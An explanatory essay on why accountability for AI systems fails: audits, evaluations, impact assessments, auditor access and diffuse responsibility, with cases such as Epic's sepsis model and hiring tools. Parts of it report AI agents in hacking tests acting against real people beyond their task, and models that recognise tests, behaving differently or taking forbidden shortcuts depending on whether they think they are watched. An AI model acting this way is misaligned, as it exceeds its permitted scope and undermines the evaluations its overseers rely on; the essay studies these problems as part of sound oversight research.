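# Why accountability for AI fails: misunderstood capabilities, unclear responsibility and reliance on technical checks

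## What accountability for AI means and which checks are meant to provide it

Accountability for AI is the duty of the people and organisations that build or use artificial intelligence to answer for what their systems do. AI systems now help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a welfare payment, and the people affected can rarely see how a decision was made. In response, governments, researchers and AI companies test and audit these systems, assess their likely impact and publish reports on their risks. These checks often fail to hold anyone accountable, and researchers disagree about why.

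### An actor, a forum and consequences

In everyday politics, "accountability" can mean openness, fairness, honesty or good management. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, Mark Bovens likened the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. Researchers later applied this definition to AI, and *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) still starts from it.

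Consequences are the most important part of the definition. Bovens argued that the possibility of a sanction, even if never imposed, distinguishes holding someone to account from merely receiving information. He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but still gets people redress, and bad publicity can end a career without any fine. Someone other than the forum may also impose the consequence, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves parliament to act on it. Openness alone does not meet the definition, since a company can publish a great deal without any particular body having to read it or ask about it.

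Bovens was less strict about the duty to explain. He wanted the actor to feel obliged to come forward, but he also counted voluntary audits, where the actor imposes the obligation on itself. This makes it hard to say whether much of AI companies' reporting counts as accountability, because they do it by choice and could stop.

The phrase "algorithmic accountability" can also mislead, because it suggests that an algorithm could be accountable in the way that it could be fast or accurate. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, call this a grammatical illusion, because the people who build and run a system are the ones who must answer for it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, sometimes treats the AI system itself as the actor, but the definition hardly works there because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or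 make it feel remorse.

### One hiring tool, part by part

Kun's example of accountability done well is pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates for employers. It trained models for each client and checked each model against the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for spotting discrimination, before delivering it. The rule uses the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a model passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. A ratio under 0.8 counts as a sign of adverse impact.

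In 2020 an outside team, Wilson and colleagues, audited pymetrics. They checked whether the company had implemented the four-fifths test correctly and whether it had used demographic data to train its models. They also looked for ways an attacker, a careless employee or a bad assumption about the data could let an unfair model through. Pymetrics passed, with some qualifications. Its staff had helped the team with the code, and the two sides had agreed to give the company 30 days to fix any problem the team found before the team made it public.

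Suppose one part of Bovens's definition were missing. With no clear actor, a rejected applicant could complain to the employer and hear that the software did the ranking, then complain to pymetrics and hear that the employer made the decision. With no forum, pymetrics could publish its impact ratios on a website and do nothing more. If the company had no duty to explain itself, outsiders would have to guess how the model worked from the list of applicants who got through. Outsiders usually do have to guess. Sandvig and colleagues, who proposed audits of algorithms in 2014, thought a company was unlikely to open its code to them.

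Kun finds that the pymetrics audit skipped questioning and debate. The audit team asked for information, formed a view among themselves, and asked for more. They also measured pymetrics against its own definition of fairness, and a debate would have been the chance to ask whether that definition was the right one. The only sanction available was publication. This counts as a consequence under Bovens's definition, but pymetrics had 30 days' notice and so had fairly little to fear from it. Kun's verdict therefore looks generous, especially since his account gives the job applicants no role.

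### Who owes an answer to whom

Pymetrics was a developer, an organisation that builds an AI model or system. Its clients were deployers, organisations that use an AI system on or for other people. One company can be both. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them) often deploy their own models. The distinction still matters because the developer controls what a system can do, while the deployer controls how its results are used.

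An auditor can ask questions and reach a judgement, but somebody else usually has to impose the consequences. This is often a regulator, a public body with legal powers over the actor. Kun cites the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which fined TikTok for improper use of children's data.

The forum can also include the affected person, such as an applicant whom the model screened out. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) treats being harmed by blameworthy action as almost always enough to make someone a member, with the power to demand explanations. Metcalf and colleagues argue that the public also needs a way to hold the regulator to account, because a regulator left alone with the companies it oversees will drift towards the companies' priorities. Environmental law offers a precedent, since citizens can go to court over an inadequate environmental impact assessment.

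In practice, the person affected by an AI system knows the least about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers keep much of what they know about their data, safety problems and internal test results inside the company. Metcalf and colleagues add that developers choose which features and effects of a system to document. Developers also have a reason not to investigate dangers too closely, since a court can hold a company liable for failing to act on a danger it knew about.

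### What each check can establish

An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has that ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have found the right prompts or tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

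Test scores are also a poor guide to behaviour in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, but their scores on standard tests hardly differed from those of more reliable models.

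An audit may include the same measurements as an evaluation. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an assessment of a named target against stated expectations, done by people separate from the builders and meant to hold someone to account. By that definition, pymetrics was doing an evaluation when it ran the four-fifths test on its own models before delivery, while Wilson and colleagues did an audit. An auditor with enough access can establish whether a company's claims are true and whether it met a given standard on a given date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it, and users change their habits. An audit also can't make up for a bad standard, since a model that passes the four-fifths test may still be useless at finding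 good employees.

Impact assessments, which usually come earlier, are structured accounts of whom a system may affect and how. The idea comes from environmental policy, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field. One scheme in the survey sorts systems into four levels by how reversible the effects are, how long they last, how vulnerable the affected people are and what recourse they have. Systems at the top level need outside peer review, publication and a human involved in the decision.

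Such an assessment can cover harms that no test measures, and it records what the builders foresaw, but it cannot show what happened to anyone. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) notes that the "impacts" on the form are only proxies for harm, and that the exercise does little without a forum that can compel changes. Bovens would probably deny that it is accountability at all. In his view, actors give account after the fact, and consultation beforehand, however useful, involves no judgement or consequences.

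The published risk report is the newest of these checks and is used mostly for frontier AI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to publishing such reports. They cover what its models can do, how that could lead to catastrophe and what the company does about it, and appear every three to six months, according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*. Such reports put a company's safety claims on record. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that regulators can use the record later if a claim turns out to be false or incomplete, but concedes that outsiders without access can confirm little beyond what the developer chooses to disclose.

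GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation in AI governance, similarly concludes that the reports add transparency but still rest largely on self-reporting. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's governance, request an outside review of a report. This brings the reports closer to an audit, though Anthropic still selects the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval.

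### In-house, commissioned and uncommissioned audits

In an in-house audit, a separate team inside the organisation does the auditing. The team can read code and logs and talk to the engineers, often early enough to change the product. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders rarely see the findings and have little trust in them. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* that a company can use a weak audit to claim that its system is sound, a practice known as audit-washing, and that an in-house team may never consider scrapping the system.

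In a commissioned audit, an outside body works under contract with the audited organisation. The pymetrics audit, with its agreed terms, was one example. Illinois will require such audits of large frontier developers, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is the first US state to do so. From January 2028, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), each of these developers must hire a third party every year to check whether it complies with the law's section on safety frameworks, which are documents that the developer writes for itself.

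A contract can give outside evaluators access, but the amount varies a good deal. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) find in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators of frontier AI have tested models through an external interface before release, without seeing the developer's live internal systems.

Academics, journalists and campaigners carry out uncommissioned audits, usually without an invitation. In the best-known case, from 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending, and reported bias against defendants of colour. These auditors choose their own targets, often because of harm to the people they speak for. Working independently leaves them with poor access to data and little legal protection, and Birhane and colleagues add that companies may retaliate or attack their methods.

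Birhane and colleagues call every auditor with a contract "internal", which can confuse readers because the word covers both a company's own staff and an outside firm it hires. The terms "in-house" for staff and "commissioned" for hired firms distinguish the two.

### The four stages of an audit

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages, though not every audit includes all of them. The auditors first decide which system to examine, what harm it might cause and to whom. For a hiring tool, they might decide to look at women's chances of selection. If they check only that, they won't notice if the tool also turns away applicants with disabilities.

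Next they choose a standard, which can be as vague as a principle of fairness or as exact as the 0.8 threshold. Lawmakers sometimes choose it for them, as New York City did for hiring tools. Then they measure, which for an impact ratio requires selection results and each applicant's group. Finally, they report to the company, a regulator or the public, and may press for changes.

Ojewale and colleagues collected 390 tools for AI audits and interviewed 35 practitioners. They found plenty of tools for managing standards and evaluating systems, but only 45 for discovering harms and few for communicating results or arguing for change. These gaps at the start and end of the process matter because an audit doesn't hold anyone to account if the auditor measures the wrong harm, however accurately, or if nobody has to act on the report.

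### Four explanations of failure

These checks often fail to hold anyone accountable, for several possible reasons. Auditors may know too little about the systems they check to judge what those systems can do. The law, the contracts and the organisations involved may not make anyone responsible, so no one has to act even on a correct finding. Technical tests may capture what is easy to measure and miss social and ethical harm. Auditors may also depend on the companies they audit, while those companies face no consequences for a bad finding.

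All four can be true of one case. For example, the developer of a hiring tool might choose and pay an auditor, who runs the four-fifths test on a model the developer has since replaced and never asks how the tool treats disabled applicants. The auditor then sends a clean report to an employer who believes the developer is responsible for the results.

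## The view that auditors do not know enough about the systems they check

Checks may fail because the people who make them misjudge what a system can do. An auditor may assume that a tool works and ask only whether it treats groups equally, when its predictions are little better than guesses. An auditor may also fail to get a model to do something dangerous and conclude that it can't. Even a powerful regulator or court will ask the company the wrong questions if it relies on either report. Anyone who holds this view can therefore argue that it comes before the other three explanations, because even an independent auditor with a broad remit and legal backing will produce a misleading audit if they have misunderstood the system.

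### Tools that auditors assume to work

A few years ago, researchers worried most that people overestimated AI. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) called this mistake the functionality assumption and found it among AI's critics as well as its sellers. Ethics guidelines, fairness research and policy proposals mostly assumed that systems worked, and focused on bias, trust or misuse.

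To challenge the assumption, they took a database of more than 800 incidents, compiled by journalism professionals, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself had led to the reported harm. Some tools had an impossible task, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down once people started using them, or did much less than the seller had promised. The cases show that a fairness check would miss many kinds of failure, but they can't show how common failure was, because the database doesn't count tools that worked.

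Raji and colleagues gave audits of hiring tools as one example. These audits focused on the four-fifths rule and rarely mentioned whether anyone had validated the tool's predictions. A program that picked applicants at random would do very well on such an audit, because in a large enough pool it would select every group at about the same rate. Raji and colleagues wanted auditors to ask first whether a product works, because one that doesn't has no benefits to weigh against its harm, and because performance is often easier to measure than fairness.

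The British Home Office cancelled visas on the basis of voice recognition results that it did not have the expertise to validate. In 2014 the BBC uncovered organised cheating in English tests for international students, and the testing company ETS then used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. It marked 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, leaving only about 3% cleared. The Home Office began cancelling visas without, at that stage, asking an expert about the voice evidence. Experts for the two sides later gave conflicting estimates of the method's error rate, from 1% to 30%. If that rate applies to the tests marked invalid, between about 340 and 10,000 accusations were wrong. Some 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, but only a fraction of them won by disproving the cheating.

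The same lack of knowledge can stop an appeals process from working. When the state of Idaho used a faulty formula to set care allowances for people with disabilities, the officials who reviewed complaints said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question a result.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in hospitals. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so an early warning could save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

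The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Outside researchers, including Andrew Wong and others in 2021, often found poor results when they tested Epic's model on their own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations, so the lowest result was worse than random guessing. Raji and colleagues took the 2021 validation as a sign that the model had not been tested enough before deployment. One suspected flaw was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who has prescribed antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so an alert at that point adds little.

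Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently, and both scored the same patients every 15 minutes. The researchers discarded any score that came after a patient met the criteria for sepsis, then set each model's alarm threshold to catch 60% of cases.

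The old version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the site, and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92. Of the patients flagged by the old version, 7% to 14% had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the new version. Even at the best site, about three in four patients flagged by the new version did not have sepsis. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a threshold that works at one hospital could perform badly at another. The comparison left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

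Epic's own tests of the new version had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, which this time was close to what the outside testers found. The outside test was useful mainly for showing how much sites differ and how many false alarms staff would have to deal with.

The continued use of the old version fits the theory less well, because its weaknesses were already known. By Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025, years after independent researchers had published those weaknesses. A defender of the view could reply that many of these hospitals still don't know how the model performs on their own patients, since health systems commonly install such tools without validating them. That is fair, but someone would then have to make the hospitals test the model.

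### Abilities that a test does not bring out

Raji and colleagues considered fears of AI that works too well premature. Those fears are no longer premature for frontier AI in 2026, and auditors now have to worry about underestimating a model as well as overestimating it. A model's score can depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to bring out its full ability.

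In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the perfect score. An auditor with only the standard result would have underestimated the model's ability by almost 30 points. That result is an example of the lower bound that Barnett and Thiergart described. The size of the shortfall is usually unknown, but here it could be measured because someone also ran the better test.

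Whether the higher score is the right one depends on what the audit is for. If it is meant to show whether a model could help someone do serious damage, the best achievable score matters, because a determined user may put in more effort than the auditor did. If it is meant to show how well a product serves its customers, the auditor should copy the setup that customers use. In 2018 a branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's face recognition service at its default setting on members of Congress, and the service falsely matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and Raji and colleagues report that at least one police client did not know the setting needed changing. The ACLU's setup was probably closer to real police use than the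 one Amazon recommended.

Specialists misjudge models too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models, was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. It gave the agents internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people, well outside the task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, and by October it could resume most of its work. It counts the incident as one of several across the sector in which agents acted in ways their operators had not intended during tests.

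### Models that recognise a test

A patient's risk score doesn't depend on whether researchers are watching, but the behaviour of the newest language models might. A model has test awareness when it recognises that it may be under test, which matters to an auditor if the model then behaves differently.

A closely related ability is recognising the user. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026), a study by researchers at the nonprofit AI lab Transluce and elsewhere, gave Claude models the names and details of 280 users while keeping the tasks the same. The tasks included grading an answer, predicting the model's own behaviour in a dilemma and responding to a borderline request. When the user was named as a well-known AI figure, Claude's stated confidence in its own predictions fell by 1.4 percentage points on average, and it graded slightly more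 harshly. The effects were small on average but larger for some users. Confidence fell by 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. In a comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to her than to an ordinary user.

Auditors should probably worry more about how rarely the models mention the user's identity in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of the reasoning the team examined in that comparison, and the older GLM-4.6 in 64%. The figure was under 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, was an exception. Zhong and colleagues did not find the shifts obviously harmful. They are concerned that many safety tests use invented people and companies, and could miss behaviour that appears only with real ones.

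In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), also from AISI, found that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

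It is less clear how much a model's recognition of a test distorts the results, and the distortion doesn't always make the model look safer than it is, as people fear it will. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study from OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as what an agent does when it meets a warning or a restriction. All six models did worse in the tests than in use, so an auditor who relied on the tests would have thought them less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and a wrong description pushed the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

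An experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), seems to contradict this finding but may be compatible with it. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment designed to elicit one, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The findings may be compatible because the added line also hints at what the test measures. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment.

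In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read the model's internal states and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness affected the results. Without one, readers can't tell whether the model looked safer than it is, less safe, or about right.

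### What 300 clean tests allow

Some arithmetic shows how much weight an audit puts on these questions. Suppose an auditor runs 300 tests of a system and sees no failures. If the system fails in a share p of cases, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1% that comes to 0.049, or about one in twenty. So the auditor can say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. (A quick way to get there is to divide three by the number of tests.)

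A limit of one per cent allows up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. A system that fails once in 200 uses would pass all 300 tests about 22% of the time, and would then fail about 5,000 times in a million uses. The auditor would need about three million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure in a million uses.

Even this modest result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the tests are like a random sample of everything people will do with the system. Suppose instead that they cover only the routine tasks that make up 90% of use. The limit for those 900,000 uses is still 1%, or 9,000 failures. But the tests give no limit for the other 100,000 uses, so the total could in principle reach 109,000 failures. The first sepsis model went wrong in roughly this way when hospitals used it on patients unlike those Epic had tested it on.

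The second assumption is that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. If it doesn't, the 1% describes only its behavior under test. With peralice's two rates, used purely as an illustration, a model that cuts corners in 7% of tests but 34% of real tasks would do so 340,000 times in a million uses, not the 70,000 expected from the tests. Running more tests would only make the estimate of the test rate more precise. The auditor needs other evidence about how the model behaves in use, and for frontier models the developer holds most of that evidence.

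### Levels of access

On this view, the remedy is to give auditors more access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for it. When the paper was published, outside audits of leading models mostly involved sending queries and reading the answers. Auditors working this way can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the result. They also can't study a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers to those without fixing the underlying flaw.

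Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own queries | Standard tests and hand-made attempts to cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Better-aimed attempts to cause failures |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model, but not to copy it | Almost everything that white-box access allows |
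| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Study of its internal workings, and further training to reveal hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, internal test results and details of use | Review of the data and of the developer's methods, and better-designed tests |

Outside-the-box access is a separate kind of access, not the highest level on a single scale. Someone could have a complete copy of a model without knowing what data went into it or how customers use it.

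Each of the problems above requires a different check. Further training can bring out abilities that prompts miss. Reading internal states can reveal test awareness that does not appear in the model's output, as Anthropic's investigators found. Comparing tests with real use, as OpenAI did, requires records of real use. A list of the sepsis model's inputs would have been enough to raise the question about antibiotics. Access makes these checks possible but is not enough on its own. Anthropic can see everything about its own models but, if Cheema is right, still has not worked out how much test awareness changes their scores.

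*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for auditing systems by querying them, because queries give concrete evidence about the system itself, work on models of any design, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more, so it conflicts less with Casper and colleagues than the titles suggest. Its boldest claim is that the results of such an audit are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which later work on test awareness has given good reason to doubt.

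### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how far to trust it, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines the whole organisation, including models that only its own staff use. The wider scope is meant to prevent what they call abstraction errors, where an auditor tests one part and draws a conclusion about the whole.

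AAL-1 matches the best practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. It requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine its risks more broadly. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. Only AAL-4 would let an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

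If auditors can rule out serious deception only at a level of assurance that nobody can yet reach, then every current audit of a frontier developer relies partly on the developer's honesty. Labelling an audit AAL-1 at least makes this limitation clear to readers.

### Objections to deeper access

Companies' first objection is that deeper access would expose their trade secrets. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. A more serious objection is that deeper access could compromise security, since anyone who steals a model's weights has a copy of the model.

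They reply that an auditor can work on a model without being able to take it away. The developer can let auditors run their analyses through a controlled interface or work in a secure room, and can bind them by contract, as other industries do. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. For the most sensitive material, they suggest letting a few members of the audit team read it on site, or having an AI system summarise it. AI summaries seem the weakest of these ideas, because the auditor would also have to check the system that wrote them.

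Secrecy can also limit what auditors publish. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Anthropic would keep the right to black out security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not black out a finding just because it was unfavourable. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

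Access to files may also be the wrong thing to ask for. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. He argues that auditors mainly need access to people. An engineer can quickly tell them which documents matter. Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews in the access they recommend, and Amodei's evaluators would work alongside employees every day. Chiodo and Edwards fear that auditors who work inside a company would come to see the staff as friends and go easy on them, which would add to the pressure on any auditor who already depends on the company for a fee. The evaluation group METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims with access to material that the public did not see, so the value of such access no longer has to be judged by argument alone.

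Deeper access would not solve the problem of test awareness either. Chiodo wants auditors to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, agrees that the problem is real but points out that sampling ordinary use won't reveal a new danger before it happens. Auditors probably need to sample real use to check their tests, and to run tests to look for dangers that haven't occurred yet. Steinhardt says the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem of test awareness.

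The shortage of experts may be the hardest objection to answer. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because a role with no counterpart can't be audited. Few organisations outside the developers could assemble such a team. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract the parts they can't do, and they want a scheme to accredit auditors. Pooling would help where skills are scattered among small groups, but it would help less where they are found almost entirely inside the developers, and training people through an accreditation scheme takes time. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors quickly, without lowering their quality, among the most urgent challenges.

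## The view that no one has been made responsible

Hospitals went on using Epic's old sepsis model long after researchers had published its weaknesses, so better-informed auditors would not have got it retired. Someone with a duty to act on those findings might have withdrawn the model or made each hospital test it. People who blame the failure of AI checks on missing responsibility argue that usually no one has that duty. An accurate audit then changes nothing, because everyone who reads it can treat the problem as someone else's.

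Accountability can fail even when nobody behaves badly. Suppose one company trains a model, another builds a product on it, a third uses the product and a fourth audits it. All four can fulfill their contracts and still leave a person who is harmed with nobody to complain to. On this view, the lack of a duty to answer for the system matters more than the auditor's lack of knowledge. Such a duty would give a company a reason to learn how its system works, whereas that knowledge alone may not make the company answerable to anyone.

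### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and described four barriers to it. She started from the idea that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through their own fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a 2022 paper by Nissenbaum, A. Feder Cooper and two colleagues, updated the barriers for machine learning, in which systems learn from data.

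The first barrier is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding anyone responsible when many people contributed to an outcome. Different teams write different parts of a program, which also depends on other companies' software and hardware. Machine learning adds the people who collect the data, decide what the model should predict, train it and monitor it. Many builders also start from another company's model, which many people also worked on. That company designed the model for general use and the builder applies it to a specific job, so each can argue that the other should have checked whether it was suitable for that job.

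"Bugs" are the second barrier. Nissenbaum objected to treating software errors as natural hazards that nobody could have prevented. The excuse has become more plausible since then, because a statistical model makes some mistakes however carefully people build it. The four researchers imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. If a clinic used it on 10,000 people, about 600 would get wrong results, and the makers could tell each of those patients that some errors were expected. If accuracy fell well below 94%, they could call the drop a bug and avoid asking whether someone had been negligent.

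The third barrier is the computer as scapegoat. A computer can cause harm, but Nissenbaum compared blaming it to blaming the bullet in a shooting. In a newer, mathematical version of this excuse, a company can present its verified error rate as if no one had chosen it, although people decided that the rate was good enough. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, responded to the findings of bias by arguing that mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, and by pointing to a measure on which its tool showed no bias. The makers of a tumour detector can also blame chance for a missed tumour, because changing only the order of the training examples can noticeably change how well the detector performs.

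Nissenbaum called the fourth barrier ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for harm through terms that customers accept with a click. They now also use trade secrecy to keep auditors out. Some blame users for misusing a product when its instructions were unclear or misleading, and the four researchers give Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

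When many hands build a system, even an honest investigator can struggle to tell who is responsible for a harm. The other three barriers work largely as excuses, which people can stop accepting. Computer scientists could have dismissed unfair results as bugs or as an unavoidable feature of statistics, but many decided that builders should find and correct unfairness. The four researchers take this as evidence that the barriers can be removed, and they regard even tracing harm through many hands as a solvable technical problem.

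### One rejected application

An invented example shows how responsibility can disappear without anyone hiding it. A bookkeeper who took two years off for cancer treatment applies for a job. The employer uses a vendor's software, which prompts a general-purpose language model to score each CV out of 100. The employer interviews everyone who scores 70 or more. The bookkeeper scores 64, but would have scored 78 without the career gap.

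The vendor has also commissioned an audit. The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex and ethnicity, all of which are above 0.8. The auditor also notices that long career gaps lower applicants' scores by about 14 points, and mentions this in the report to the vendor.

| | Knows | Controls | Has promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model performs on general tests | The model and its updates | To the vendor: a working service, with no commitment about hiring |
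| Software vendor | The scoring instructions, the scores and the auditor's report | The instructions and the choice of model | To the employer: a ranking, with the decision left to the employer |
| Employer | The job, the cut-off and who was rejected | The cut-off, and whether anyone reads the low-scoring CVs | To the applicant: fair consideration |
| Auditor | The impact ratios and the penalty for career gaps | Only its own report | To the vendor: correct impact ratios for sex and ethnicity |

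Only the employer promised the bookkeeper anything, and it doesn't know about the penalty. The vendor knows, and could probably remove the penalty by rewriting its instructions, but it promised only a ranking. The auditor has done everything its contract required. The model developer has never heard of the vendor's scoring scheme. If the bookkeeper complains, the employer and the vendor can each refer her to the other, and the developer can point to its terms of use.

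The auditor found the problem, but the audit failed because nobody had to act on the finding. A clause in the vendor's contracts could have changed that, for example by requiring the vendor to send every audit finding to its customers and to respond to each one within 30 days.

A company can be plainly responsible for an AI system and still not have to explain its failures. Between 2014 and 2017 Amazon developed its own tool for scoring job applicants. The tool learned from ten years of hiring, mostly of men, and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon dropped the project when it could not reliably correct the bias. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, points out that the tool never had an independent audit and that Amazon has not published a review of what went wrong. Amazon was clearly responsible, as both developer and deployer, so the case counts against many hands as a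 complete explanation of why accountability fails.

Frimpong also uses the term "accountability debris" for responsibility that remains unsettled after a system is withdrawn. An organisation may avoid assigning blame for a withdrawn tool because doing so would create legal risk, and is then less likely to learn what to avoid next time. Nobody outside Amazon has established whether three years of its tool's recommendations affected how its recruiters judge applicants.

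### Moral crumple zones

When responsibility is unclear, blame may fall on whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for the failure of a whole system, which protects the technology.

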